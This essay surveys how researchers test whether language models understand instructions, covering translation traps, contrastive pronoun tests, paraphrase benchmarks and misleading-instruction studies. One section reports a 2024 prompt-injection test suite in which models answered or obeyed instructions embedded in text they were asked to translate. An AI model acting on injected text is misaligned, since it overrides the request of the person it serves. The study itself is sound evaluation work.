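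Hofstadter then wrote the French himself, adding *à elle* ("belonging to her") or *à lui* ("belonging to him") to each item, and asked for an English translation. He got "his own car and his own car". This is a worse failure, because his French stated whose each item was.

The English states both genders outright, so the system could find them without knowing anything about couples. To avoid the original error, it needed to preserve that distinction, which French usually drops. A blog post, *Douglas Hofstadter on the limitations of machine translation* (2018), attributed the error to a lack of common-sense knowledge, which was also Bar-Hillel's diagnosis, but that explanation doesn't quite fit.

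Google Translate did no better with German and Chinese passages. A German sentence about universities after the First World War uses the feminine noun *Wissenschaftlerinnen* and means that women scholars were out of the question. Google Translate rendered it as "scientists did not question anyway". In a Chinese memoir, it translated the name of a man called Zhongshu, whose second character means "book", as "the book".

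Hofstadter concluded that Google Translate was "all about bypassing or circumventing the act of understanding language". He expected even vastly larger databases to make no difference, because the statistics related words only to other words, not to ideas. He did not rule out machine understanding in principle, but he believed machines would need ideas, emotions and experiences like a person's before they could translate well.

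Hofstadter's examples show that the system made serious errors on sentences a competent reader finds easy, but not how often it did so. He denied picking out bad cases and wrote that nearly every paragraph he tried led to blunders, but he didn't count them. He also explained individual errors with more confidence than the output justified. For instance, he wrote that the system translated *Ungeraden* (here, political undesirables) as "odd" because that was nearly always the translation in its database. In a comment on a reply to the essay, a doctoral student in language technology objected that such explanations could only be guesswork, and that Google's engineers had set out to represent the meaning of whole sentences.

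The sinologist Victor Mair replied in Language Log's *Don't blame Google Translate* (2018). He translated the Chinese passage himself and agreed that the machine's version was poor, but thought nobody should expect it to match a skilled human. In his view, machine translation is useful for getting the gist of a text in a language one cannot read. This does not address Hofstadter's claim about understanding, but Mair's discussion does weaken one of Hofstadter's examples, a phrase that names an aide to the emperor and that Google Translate rendered as "South study walking". Mair suspected a technical term and looked it up, and Hofstadter, who found the phrase opaque, had to search the web. A reader who understood everything else in the passage could also have failed to translate the phrase without knowing this one fact about the Qing court.

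Shallit (2018), in *Doug Hofstadter, Flight, and AI*, accepted much of the criticism of the translations but rejected Hofstadter's conclusions from it. He compared complaining that a program doesn't read as people do to complaining that an aeroplane doesn't flap its wings, and argued that the quality of the translation is what matters. He also doubted that a translator needs to have had the experiences a text describes, since he could translate a passage about war without having been in one. A reader answered that Hofstadter was asking how intelligent the translator is, where intelligence means making analogies and having fluid concepts. Shallit found this too vague to test.

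Shallit is right that the output should decide whether a system understands, provided that the test sentences are ones where following the wording alone would give the wrong meaning. Hofstadter's household example is a useful test because a system can translate every phrase acceptably and still get the meaning of the whole passage wrong.

Hofstadter has since changed his expectations a great deal. In a podcast interview transcribed in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* (2023), he listed translation among the abilities that had improved faster than he thought possible, and called the collapse of his core beliefs "a very traumatic experience". He added that the models still made many mistakes. When Horgan asked him in *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza* (2025) whether ChatGPT still frightened him, Hofstadter answered that all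 of today's AI did. These statements count against his prediction that more data would not help, but they are not new tests of translation, and today's models differ from the 2018 system in how they were trained as well as in the amount of text they were trained on.

### Choosing between two translations

Researchers had already begun to turn traps like Hofstadter's into large tests that a program can mark. In a contrastive test, the system receives a source sentence, the text before it, and two or more translations that differ in a single decisive word. It does not have to write anything. The tester computes the probability that the system assigns to each version y, given the source x and the context c, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens:

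P(y | x, c) = ∏ P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x, c)

The system gets the item right if it assigns the highest probability to the correct version. The versions differ only in the decisive word, so any preference must come from that word and its effect on what follows.

The best-known test set, ContraPro, dates from 2018 and has 12,000 English–German items. Each tests whether a system correctly translates "it" as *er*, *sie* or *es*, so guessing would score about 33 per cent. A French counterpart from 2020 has 14,000 items with two versions each. ContraWSD tests word senses in the same way, with about 7,000 sentences.

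Ordinary quality scores barely reflect these errors, because a wrong pronoun changes only one short word, however badly it misleads the reader. Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*. Their baseline, a small open model called EuroLLM 1.7B, scored 83.14 per cent on ContraPro when it could see one preceding sentence. They then retrained one of its attention heads, components that control how much each word draws on the others, so that the German pronoun drew more on the noun it stands for. Accuracy rose by 2.72 percentage points, while BLEU, the word-overlap score, went from 21.41 to 21.33 on a separate set of film subtitles.

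Ataee and colleagues tested 12 language models on DiscEvalMT, an older English–French set with 200 pronoun items and 200 word-choice items, all written by hand. The river example appears four times with the same English and a different French context. In these contexts, the river is a *rivière*, a *fleuve*, and, in deliberately loose translations, something like a *piscine* (swimming pool) or a *cinéma*. The right pronoun is *la* in two cases and *le* in the other two, so a system that always uses the masculine pronoun scores 50 per cent.

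Instead of reading off probabilities, Ataee and colleagues asked each model to pick translation 1 or 2. They presented every item twice, with the order swapped, and measured how far the order affected the result:

inconsistency = |A₁ − A₂| / (A₁ + A₂)

Here A₁ is the accuracy when the correct translation comes first and A₂ the accuracy when it comes second. A model that always answers "1" has A₁ = 1 and A₂ = 0, which gives an inconsistency of 1 and an average accuracy of 50 per cent. Llama 3.2, a small model, came close to this under one prompt, with 50 per cent accuracy and an inconsistency of 0.98, so its answers barely depended on the text.

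The table compares earlier systems with three that Ataee and colleagues ran. Their figures come from the half of the items they kept for final testing, and the two language models were instructed to reason step by step.

| System | Pronouns (% correct) | Word choice (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Translator by the creators of the test, 2018 | 72 | 57 |
| Translator given both sentences joined together, 2020 | 82 | 55 |
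| Method based on a quality-estimation score, 2022 | 83 | 68 |
| NLLB-200 (small version), a dedicated translation model | 64 | 54 |
| Phi-4, an open language model | 87 | 92 |
| GPT-4o | 97 | 96 |

The jump is large, especially in word choice, where the earlier translators were barely above chance. However, NLLB-200 was at a disadvantage because it had to write its own translation. A program credited it with whichever option its translation resembled more, so different but acceptable wording could lower its score.

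Small differences in the table mean little, because GPT-4o scored 97 per cent on one half of the pronoun items and 88 per cent on the other half with the same prompt. Adding step-by-step reasoning to the same set-up raised GPT-4o's score from 92 to 97 per cent but lowered GPT-4's from 95 to 88.

When the models had to write the second sentence themselves, the stronger models tended to gain most from reasoning, which Ataee and colleagues call a "wise get wiser" effect. Several weaker models did worse when they used reasoning.

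GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer flagship models have little room left to improve on this test. Even a score near 100 would not show whether a model understands what it translates. A model can get the pronoun items right by finding the noun and using its gender, and the reasoning prompt told the models to look for it. Most of the word-choice items could be answered by copying the word used in the context. For example, the correct translation of "attack" is *attaque* or *assaut*, whichever the context used. The results show that current models use the previous sentence, which many older translators did not do reliably. Items like the vase and the box would be a harder test, because no rule about gender or repetition selects the right noun. The DiscEvalMT items have also been public since 2018, so models may have been trained on some of them.

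### Idioms

An idiom is a phrase whose meaning does not follow from its words. Hofstadter called Google Translate's output "a heap of bull" and, in passing, tried the phrase on the program, which translated it as *un tas de taureau*, using the French word for the animal. Translation was also weakest on idioms and cultural metaphors among the specially written categories in the Lost in Translation benchmark.

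A contrastive test item for an idiom pairs a translation of its meaning with a word-for-word one. For "He kicked the bucket", the French options could be *Il a cassé sa pipe* (literally "he broke his pipe", an idiom that also means he died) and the literal *Il a donné un coup de pied dans le seau*. If the context is a funeral, choosing the literal version is good evidence of shallow processing.

Choosing the idiomatic translation of "kicked the bucket" is weaker evidence of deep processing, because a system may have stored the two phrases as equivalents. A better test uses the phrase both ways. The man dies in "He kicked the bucket, and they buried him on Friday" but not in "He kicked the bucket, and water ran across the floor". A system that relies on the stored pair will use the idiomatic translation in both sentences, and one that translates word for word will use the literal translation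 in both. To get both right, the system has to use the rest of the sentence, though even then "buried" and "water" could serve as surface cues. A tester could rule this out with a sentence about a gravedigger who literally kicks a bucket.

### Answering the text instead of translating it

A system that replies "Canberra" when asked to translate "What is the capital of Australia?" into German has treated the text as a question addressed to it. A translator built only to convert text is unlikely to make this mistake, but a language model receives the request and the text as one stream of words, and it has been trained to answer questions as well as translate them.

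In *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation*, Miceli-Barone and Sun (2024) measured how often systems answer a question instead of translating it. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in the material that a system is supposed to process. The researchers tested the systems entered in a major 2024 translation competition, and general-purpose models such as GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3. One version of the test contained only questions, and five others added text meant to make the system answer. GPT-4o mini classified each output as a translation, an answer or something else. A cruder check recorded whether the output ended in a question mark, as a translated question should.

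The figures below are averages over all language pairs. The "competing instruction" is the simplest of the five attacks.

| Type of system | Judged an answer, plain question (%) | Judged an answer, competing instruction (%) | No final question mark, competing instruction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose language models | 6 | 46 | 38 |
| Language models tuned for translation | 6 | 26 | 5 |
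| Commercial online services | 7 | 14 | 6 |

The 6 or 7 per cent for plain questions is probably mostly judging error. Nearly all of the online services' outputs ended in a question mark, so few can have been answers. The 26 per cent for the tuned models is doubtful for the same reason, since 95 per cent of their outputs ended in a question mark. For the general-purpose models the two measures roughly agree, and about a quarter of their outputs were not in the target language. So it is safe to say that general-purpose models often answered, and that specialised systems answered much less often than the judge's figures indicate.

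A more elaborate attack narrowed the gap. The judge classed 39 per cent of the general-purpose models' outputs as answers, 31 per cent of the tuned models' and 32 per cent of the online services'. The failure rates by the question-mark check were 16, 8 and 8 per cent respectively.

Whether larger models do better is still an open question. Miceli-Barone and Sun report that earlier work on simpler tasks found larger models more easily diverted. In their own results, the tuned models resisted diversion better than general-purpose ones, even though most of the tuned models were built on smaller models.

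They also report that better translators resisted attacks better, but the relationship is weak. On average, systems that scored ten BLEU points higher had an attack score about 0.016 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, and translation quality accounted for only about 14 per cent of the variation between systems. The attack score combines several measures and was about 0.26 for the main types of system even without an attack. Translation quality is also not the same as model size. The tests took place in 2024, so the rates are not estimates for the models that have since replaced these systems.

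A system that answers "Canberra" has evidently understood the question, so it does not fail because its understanding of that sentence is too shallow. A word-by-word translator such as Babelfish would have passed this test without understanding anything, because it had no way to answer questions. Resistance to a competing instruction is therefore poor evidence of deep processing, and the specialised systems may have done well because their training was narrow.

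A system that answers a question it was asked to translate has mistaken the role of the text. A court interpreter who hears "Where were you on Tuesday night?" understands the question but doesn't answer it, because the lawyer is speaking to the witness. Similarly, the person who asked for a translation wants the question translated, so a system that replies to it has misread the request as a whole, even though it read the question itself correctly.

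The wording of an instruction often doesn't settle whether a system should follow it or translate it. If a user who asked for translations changes her mind, the system should follow her new instruction. If the same words appear in a letter she has pasted in, it should translate them. Given only the sentence, neither a system nor a person could tell these cases apart. Miceli-Barone and Sun's test leaves some doubt about which case applied, because a general-purpose model could have taken the added instruction as coming from its user.

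A tester could reduce the doubt by stating clearly where the quoted text begins and ends and who wrote it, then rerunning the same items. If the model stopped answering, it had probably misjudged who was speaking. If it correctly attributed the command to the letter but still obeyed it, disregard would be the more likely explanation, though not certain.

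## Rewording an instruction while keeping its meaning

A user can word the same instruction in many ways. "Write a blog post of at least 400 words" and "Write an article for a blog, no shorter than 400 words" ask for the same thing, so a model that follows the meaning should do equally well on both. Researchers check this with an invariance test on paraphrases of the prompt, but a model that would give the same answer even to a nonsensical prompt can also pass.

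### How researchers build a paraphrase test

The tester starts with questions or instructions that have a known correct response and writes several rewordings of each. The tester then discards any rewording that changes the meaning, runs the model on the rest, and compares the results. The same steps work for commands given to robots.

A large test needs thousands of rewordings, so a language model usually writes them. The main risk is that the model changes something that matters. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of whether models would attend first to a living being or to an object, instructed the rewriting model to keep every number, the setting and the order of the two options, and not to add hazards or moral rules. Two judges then checked each rewording for equivalent meaning, unchanged task constraints, natural English and a substantial change of wording. The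 study dropped any rewording that either judge rejected on any of these criteria, which left 262 prompts. Without the check for changed wording, near-copies of the originals could have made the models look more stable than they were.

People can also check whether a paraphrase keeps the meaning. For *Hallucination-R1* (2026), at least three graduate students reviewed each of 500 pairs of questions. They had to reject a pair if the paraphrase added, removed or changed an entity, a relation, a condition or the intended answer. A majority vote decided whether to keep each pair.

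A tester can compare average accuracy under each wording or count the questions on which the result changes, and these two methods can give very different impressions. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right with each of two wordings. Its average is the same, but if it missed ten entirely different questions the second time, 20 of its answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

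### Average scores in older and current models

In 2023, Sclar and colleagues showed that a language model's accuracy could shift when they changed only the separators, capital letters and spacing in a prompt. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews this research and also describes a study in which Cao and colleagues compared the best and worst phrasings of the same requests. Llama-2-70B-chat, an open model from 2023, scored 9.38 per cent on the worst phrasings and 45.48 points higher on the best.

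*State of What Art?* (2024) compared 20 models on 39 tasks and found that paraphrasing the instructions changed which models performed best. Some of the paraphrases might have appeared in the models' training data, so the researchers repeated the test with instructions that people wrote after the models' training ended. The results were similarly inconsistent.

Paraphrasing has much less effect on the average scores of most current models. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice tests. They made three kinds of paraphrase, one that changed words, one that changed sentence structure and one with no restrictions, and recorded the largest drop in accuracy among the three. This drop averaged 0.38 points over the six tests for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.88 for Llama 3.3 70B. Typos and wrongly split or merged words lowered accuracy far more,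 by 6.49 and 7.49 points for the same two models.

GPT-5 was an exception, dropping 5.66 points under paraphrase, but Romanou and colleagues ran it with minimal reasoning. They conclude that the leading commercial models are about as sensitive to prompt changes as smaller ones. For Claude, the evidence for that conclusion comes mostly from typos and other damage to words.

Two other studies found similar results. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, none of the four models tested on the reworded prompts reliably changed how often it attended to the living being first. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) gave models 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test with no extra instructions, with instructions to act as an expert, or with a fixed answer format. GPT-5 scored between 98.6 and 98.8 per cent each time. The second study is weaker evidence about paraphrase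 because the wording of its questions stayed the same.

Wording can matter more in tasks without a correct answer. *AlienBench* (2026) asked models to imagine a creature from an alien planet, using a baseline prompt and five rewordings written by hand. Mistral Large 4 averaged 5.16 on a novelty score with the baseline prompt and up to 7.97 with the rewordings. Each model produced only ten responses per rewording, so some of the difference may be due to chance. The reworded prompts may also have differed in tone.

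Romanou and colleagues also measured how much individual answers changed. If pᵢ is the share of versions of question i that the model gets right, the variance in its results has two parts:

V(item) = variance of pᵢ across questions

V(prompt) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over all questions

Two models can both score 80 per cent but have different sources of variance. One gets the same eight of every ten questions right in every version of the prompt, so all its variance is in V(item). The other gets every question right in four out of five versions and every question wrong in the fifth, so all its variance is in V(prompt).

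Romanou and colleagues report that V(prompt) makes up as much as half of the total for some models. The share can be this large even when a model's answers hardly ever change. For example, if a model answered 98 per cent of questions correctly every time and got the other 2 per cent right half the time, V(prompt) would be about half of the total. The figure also includes the effects of typos and stray characters, not just paraphrases. Because the researchers ran each prompt only once, it may include some random variation too.

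### Ten versions of every instruction

The questions in these tests have short answers. The instructions people give assistants are longer and often contain several requirements. IFEval, a widely used set of 541 such instructions, uses only requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words, a forbidden word or a response entirely in capital letters. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends it to IFEval++ with nine variants of each instruction, and tests 46 models.

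One original instruction asks for a blog post of at least 400 words about sleeping well. Each instruction has three variants of each of these types:

- A rewording asks for the same thing, for example by saying that "the post should be at least 400 words long".
- A distractor adds a compatible requirement, such as plain text with a blank line between paragraphs. The program still checks only the original requirements.
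- A reconfiguration changes a requirement or the task, for example by asking for around 450 words.

Only the rewordings are a pure test of invariance. The reconfigured instruction about sleep is closer to a sensitivity test, because an 800-word post satisfies "at least 400 words" but not "around 450 words".

Dong and colleagues score the results with a measure they call reliable@k. An instruction scores 1 if the model passes all k versions of it and 0 if it fails any, and reliable@k is the average over the 541 instructions. In the table, each of the three middle columns covers the original and three variants of one type, so k is 4. The column for all ten versions gives reliable@10.

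| Model | Original only (%) | With rewordings (%) | With distractors (%) | With reconfigurations (%) | All ten versions (%) | Relative fall, original to all ten (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9 | 90.4 | 86.5 | 88.7 | 78.4 | 18.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1 | 88.9 | 80.0 | 80.6 | 71.0 | 22.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6 | 48.4 | 41.0 | 37.8 | 27.9 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0 | 41.4 | 33.3 | 34.2 | 22.2 | 61.8 |

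GPT-5 had the smallest relative fall in score of the 46 models, and Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, had the largest. A high score on the original instructions did not guarantee a small fall. Gemma-3-27B ranked 17th among the open models on the originals but 7th on all ten versions.

The 18.3 per cent fall overstates how much rewording affects GPT-5. With rewordings alone, its score fell from 95.9 to 90.4, a relative fall of 5.7 per cent. Even this figure depends on the number of versions, because each extra version is another chance to fail. With a single rewording, GPT-5 passed both versions of 93.3 per cent of the instructions. So when it passed the original, it also passed the rewording about 97 per cent of the time (93.3 ÷ 95.9).

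GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and newer models may do better. Developers can also raise the score by training on similar instructions. Dong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on good responses to other variants of the IFEval instructions, leaving out only exact copies of the test prompts. Its score on all ten versions rose from 34.8 to above 45 per cent, while training on general instructions slightly lowered it. The model became more consistent on instructions very like those it was trained on, but this does not show that it would be more consistent on others.

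### Reading the requirement and meeting it

A model that stops at 390 words when asked for "at least 400 words" may have understood the instruction but failed to carry it out, because counting words while writing is hard. IFEval++ has many requirements of this sort. Across six of the stronger models, requests for a title in a particular format were the easiest, with average accuracy of 99.1 per cent and a score of 96.0 per cent on all ten versions. Requests to write entirely in capital letters were the hardest, with average accuracy of 79.7 per cent and a score of 38.7 per cent on all ten versions. Dong and colleagues suggest that models have trouble recognising which tokens contain lower-case letters. A model that writes a page of capitals with one lower-case letter has evidently understood the request.

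Dong and colleagues' first experiment, on the small model Qwen3-8B, also points to execution. They took 48 prompts with a length limit and varied the limit in steps of ten words. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make the model fail many prompts it had passed. The new instruction was, if anything, easier, since any response that satisfies the first limit also satisfies the second. A misreading of "610" probably doesn't explain this. More likely, the small change led the model to write a different text, which happened to be too long.

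Dong and colleagues also let models try each prompt several times and counted it as passed if any response met the requirements. With three tries, the small models Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B overtook Llama 3.3 70B's score of 71.0. Many of the original failures were therefore probably slips in carrying out the instruction, since a model that consistently misread it would gain little from trying again. This evidence is not conclusive, because more tries also give a model more chances to meet a requirement by luck.

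A pass-or-fail score treats a 390-word response the same as a 40-word one. If testers recorded how far each response missed the limit, a near miss would suggest that the model understood the instruction but failed to carry it out, while a large miss would suggest that it misread or ignored the limit. The score also doesn't measure content, so a 400-word post about gardening would pass the instruction about sleep.

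### Scattered or clustered failures

If the wording alone decided whether a model failed, its failures would be spread fairly evenly across the instructions, but if some instructions were hard for the model, its failures would be concentrated on those. The published scores are enough to check roughly which is the case.

GPT-5 passed 95.9 per cent of the original instructions. If it had the same chance of passing every version of every instruction, independently of the others, it would pass all ten versions of about 66 per cent of the instructions (0.959¹⁰ ≈ 0.66). It actually passed all ten for 78.4 per cent, so its failures cluster on certain instructions. The same calculation gives about 44 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B, compared with an observed 71.0 per cent, and less than 1 per cent for Qwen3-0.6B, compared with an observed 22.2 per cent.

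On the same assumption about difficulty, GPT-5 fails an average of 0.41 of the ten versions of each instruction. An instruction counts as a failure if GPT-5 fails at least one version, which happens for 21.6 per cent of instructions. On average, it fails about 1.9 versions of each of these instructions (0.41 ÷ 0.216) and passes about eight.

The calculation assumes that the variants are as easy as the originals. If they are harder, the prediction for scattered failures would be below 66 per cent, and the evidence for clustering would be stronger. If they are easier, the evidence would be weaker, but it would disappear only if GPT-5 passed about 97.8 per cent of the variants, compared with 95.9 per cent of the originals. This seems unlikely, because most of the variants add or change a requirement, which Dong and colleagues expect to make the task harder.

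Clustering is consistent with the view that many failures come from requirements that are hard for the models to meet, such as writing only in capitals. Misreading could also cause clustering if several wordings of the same instruction are confusing.

Some failures come from randomness in text generation, not from the wording. Dong and colleagues measured this by giving four openly released models each original instruction ten times. Llama 3.3 70B passed all ten attempts on 85.6 per cent of the instructions, compared with 71.0 per cent for the ten different versions. The difference cannot be attributed to rewording, because the ten versions include distractors and changed requirements. The repeated attempts also used random sampling, while in the main test the models chose the most probable token at each step. To isolate the effect of rewording, a tester would need to compare ten rewordings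 with ten repetitions under the same settings.

### Does the rewording mean the same?

A model makes no error by responding differently to two instructions that mean different things. Wahle gives the example of "We met at the club" and "We met at the nightclub", which mean the same only if the club is a nightclub and not, say, a sports club. A program that replaces words with near-synonyms can easily change the meaning in this way.

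Dong and colleagues used a language model to look for flawed variants. They gave it the code that would mark the responses, so that it could spot instructions whose responses the code would mark wrongly. To test this checker, they had a language model deliberately put errors into 3,000 prompts, and the checker caught 2,997. But deliberate errors may be easier to notice than a slight, unintended change of meaning.

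A few missed errors could matter a lot, because one flawed variant can make a model fail the whole instruction. If 1 per cent of the variants were flawed, about 8.6 per cent of the instructions would have at least one flawed variant among their nine (1 − 0.99⁹). If GPT-5 failed all of these instructions but would otherwise have passed them, the flaws would account for about half of its 17.5-point fall. Dong and colleagues argue that most variants must be valid, because GPT-5 passed all ten versions of 78.4 per cent of the instructions. This is a good reason to trust those instructions, but it doesn't show whether the variants of the other 21.6 per cent are valid.

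Even instructions written by people can be faulty. One of the original IFEval prompts required exactly six asterisks but showed seven. Another required the model to repeat a sentence containing commas without using any commas. Before running their tests, Dong and colleagues corrected the faults they found.

Romanou and colleagues accepted a change to a question if the correct answer stayed the same and the question still contained the information needed to find it, which is a looser standard than sameness of meaning. Of the altered questions they checked, 99.8 per cent kept all the crucial information. Their standard is strict enough for multiple-choice questions, but not for an instruction whose tone or emphasis should affect the response. They used GPT-4o both to write the paraphrases and to judge them, and had people check some.

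Paraphrases can also be easier for a model than the originals. Romanou and colleagues suggest that a language model paraphrasing a question may standardise its language or use phrasing that suits other models. Wahle had models rewrite instructions to improve results and reports average gains of 6.4 per cent in writing titles and 6.3 per cent in summarising. Small average drops under machine-written paraphrases may therefore understate how much people's own phrasing lowers performance.

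It would help to know in advance which rewordings matter. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* tested whether six features of grading prompts, including sentence structure, length and choice of verb, explained how well the models' grades agreed. None explained more than a random grouping of the prompts would have.

### Differences created by the marking

The marking can also make a model look less consistent than it is. A program that checks for "50 years" may mark "Fifty years" as partly wrong, so a rewording that leads the model to write the number in words will appear to lower its accuracy. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the sensitivity in earlier studies arose this way. They tested seven models on six sets of questions, each with 12 prompt templates that varied the instructions and often the answer-option labels and the requested answer format.

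For the multiple-choice questions, they compared two ways of marking. The older method uses the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options, not its written reply. This can go wrong when a template requires an answer such as "I have chosen option B", since a model that complies will start with "I", not a letter. The other method uses a second language model to check whether the reply matches the correct answer.

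On school science questions, the accuracy of the small model Gemma 2 ranged from 25 to 90 per cent under the older method, with a standard deviation of 28 points across the templates. When a language model marked the replies, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. The ranking of the four open models became much more stable, as the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. Paraphrasing can also make model judges unreliable, but this judge could compare each reply with the correct answer, and it largely agreed with human markers.

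Two further results suggest that the marking method caused the variation. Marking mathematics problems with a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as marking them with the language model. The variation also shrank for two older models that Hua and colleagues tested, so the improvement was not due to newer models being steadier.

But individual answers did change. Human markers checked 600 answers from each set, covering 50 questions under each of the 12 templates. For 73 per cent of the questions overall, the model was either right under every template or wrong under every template. Hua and colleagues take this as evidence that the template has little effect, but the result changed for more than a quarter of the questions. Gemma 2's results changed on 14 per cent of the school science questions, even though its average barely moved, because gains on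 some questions offset losses on others.

Not all of these changes came from wording. The templates for the mathematics problems also used different worked examples, and some templates for questions about stories were written in the style of a detective novel or a quiz show. But a test that changed only the wording gave similar figures. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) asked models multiple-choice questions in their original wording and in five paraphrases. On average, the models gave more than one answer to 15 to 30 per cent of the questions.

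Hua and colleagues' criticism applies less directly to IFEval++, whose instructions are usually about the form of the response. Its marking program can still be wrong. The original version could count only the letters a to z, so it could not check an instruction to use "#" at least four times until Dong and colleagues changed it.

### How consistent are people?

People also respond differently to different wordings, so a model can match them without being perfectly consistent. Psychologists expect two versions of the same test to give the same person about the same result, which they call parallel-forms reliability. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) treats models' sensitivity to wording as a lack of this reliability. It cites research in which a model's personality profile depended on whether the answer options were labeled with letters or numbers.

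To compare people and models fairly, a tester would give both the same rewordings and mark their responses in the same way. The tester would also have to allow for memory, because a person who saw ten versions of an instruction in a row would soon recognise it and could repeat an earlier response, whereas a model usually starts afresh with each prompt. The tester could leave weeks between versions or give each version to a different group.

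Both people and models should also receive some instructions twice in the same words. People get tired and make careless mistakes, and models sample words at random, so both will sometimes change their response even when the wording stays the same. The useful measure is how much more often they change it after a rewording than after an exact repeat.

The studies of instructions and questions described above do not compare the models with people. Dong and colleagues had no human participants, and Hua and colleagues used people only to mark the models' answers. Nobody can tell from these results whether GPT-5's 90.4 per cent on the original and three rewordings is higher or lower than a careful person would score.

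*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) comes closer, because it gave the same everyday reasoning problems to people and models. Some pairs of problems differed by a single word, and others presented the same problem in different ways. People and models were inconsistent in similar ways on these pairs. The researchers also considered whether the people had just not been paying attention, and later asked them again about questions they had got wrong.

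These results make it harder to argue that inconsistency alone shows that a model is unlike a person. But changing a single word can change what a question means, so many of the pairs were not paraphrases. People could be as inconsistent as models on such problems and still understand a requirement like "at least 400 words" the same way however it was worded.

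## Changing the meaning while keeping the form

A sensitivity test can catch a program that passes invariance tests by ignoring its instructions, because the wording barely changes but the correct response does. For example, "Sort these letters by date, oldest first" and "Sort these letters by date, newest first" differ by one word. A program that puts the oldest letter on top whenever it sees "sort" and "date" will get the second request backwards.

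Mistakes on a test like this are also easier to interpret. A pile in exactly reverse order suggests that the program can sort by date but missed the word "newest", while a jumbled pile suggests that it can't sort by date.

### Misleading instructions

Around 2021, many researchers assumed that written instructions help a language model learn a task for the same reason they help people. *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* (Webson and Pavlick, 2021) tested this assumption by giving models the wrong instructions. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "Weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq" does not follow from "No weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq yet."

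They wrote more than 30 templates for presenting the two sentences. Some included the right question, such as whether the reader can infer one sentence from the other, and some included a misleading question, such as whether the text was sports news. Others had an irrelevant remark about boiling bonito flakes between the sentences, or nothing at all. The models then learned from between 4 and 256 worked examples, whose labels were always correct for the original task.

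The models learned about as fast with the remark about bonito flakes as with a proper instruction. GPT-3, the largest model in the study, did about equally well after 16 examples whether the instruction was right, misleading or irrelevant. Smaller models usually did worse with at least one kind of misleading instruction, but the kind varied by model. Most models did much worse when there was no text between the sentences, so they made some use of the extra text, perhaps only as a separator.

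The worked examples make these results less damning. In one set of 30 examples, the second sentence followed from the first in 17 but paraphrased it in only one. A person might well follow the examples too if the instructions were about paraphrase but the examples fit a different task.

Tests without worked examples avoid this problem, but most of the models barely beat guessing on them. The exception was T0, an early model trained on instructions for many tasks. Its smaller version did about as well with misleading instructions as with good ones. T0++, a version trained on more tasks, was the only model whose scores differed significantly between all the kinds of template, but it still did well with some bad templates.

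Webson and Pavlick had assumed that people would do badly with irrelevant instructions. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023), in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, tested this with paid volunteers, each of whom saw one test item and a few control items. They chose sentences for which the misleading instruction and the original task had opposite answers. In one item, volunteers read a passage saying that male rabbits are bucks and female rabbits are does, then decided whether the sentence "A female rabbit is called a buck" shares many words with the passage. The answer is yes, but someone who judged whether the sentence follows from the passage would say no.

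People mostly did what the misleading instructions asked. When the instruction was irrelevant, they did the original task of judging whether one sentence followed from the other, much as the models did. So a model that does well despite an irrelevant instruction, such as a remark about bonito flakes, may just be making the same sensible guess as a person. Doing well despite a misleading instruction is the better sign of shallow processing. T0++ and another instruction-trained model, Flan-T5, often did the original task despite misleading instructions, and GPT-3.5 did so to a lesser extent. GPT-4 was closer to people, but its results varied a lot. When the instruction asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, every person answered that question, but GPT-4 always answered the original one.

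### Asking for the wrong answer

In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) ran a similar test on five recent models from the Qwen3.5 family, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. They gave instructions that reversed or altered the usual task, rather than unrelated ones. They asked for an incorrect option in a multiple-choice question, the opposite of a text's sentiment, or twice the answer to an arithmetic problem.

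They marked every response against the ordinary correct answer y. If a is the model's answer to the normal instruction and b its answer to the altered one, the failure rate is:

failure rate = P(b = y | a = y)

The table gives the failure rate in per cent, averaged over three wordings of each instruction. The rate covers only questions the model answers correctly when asked normally, which keeps it from passing by accident on questions it can't answer.

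| Test material | 0.8B | 2B | 4B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School reading questions (RACE-Middle) | 95.72 | 97.97 | 80.74 | 25.09 | 4.15 |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 79.75 | 92.06 | 36.06 | 20.06 | 0.53 |
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 93.57 | 84.14 | 36.83 | 49.92 | 8.63 |
| Arithmetic problems (MultiArith) | 60.69 | 21.51 | 19.91 | 5.19 | 17.73 |

Random guessing would give a failure rate of about 25 per cent on the four-option questions and 50 per cent on the reviews. The smallest models failed far more often than this, so they were biased towards the usual answer. The largest model mostly followed the altered instruction, but it did worse than the 9-billion-parameter model on the arithmetic problems.

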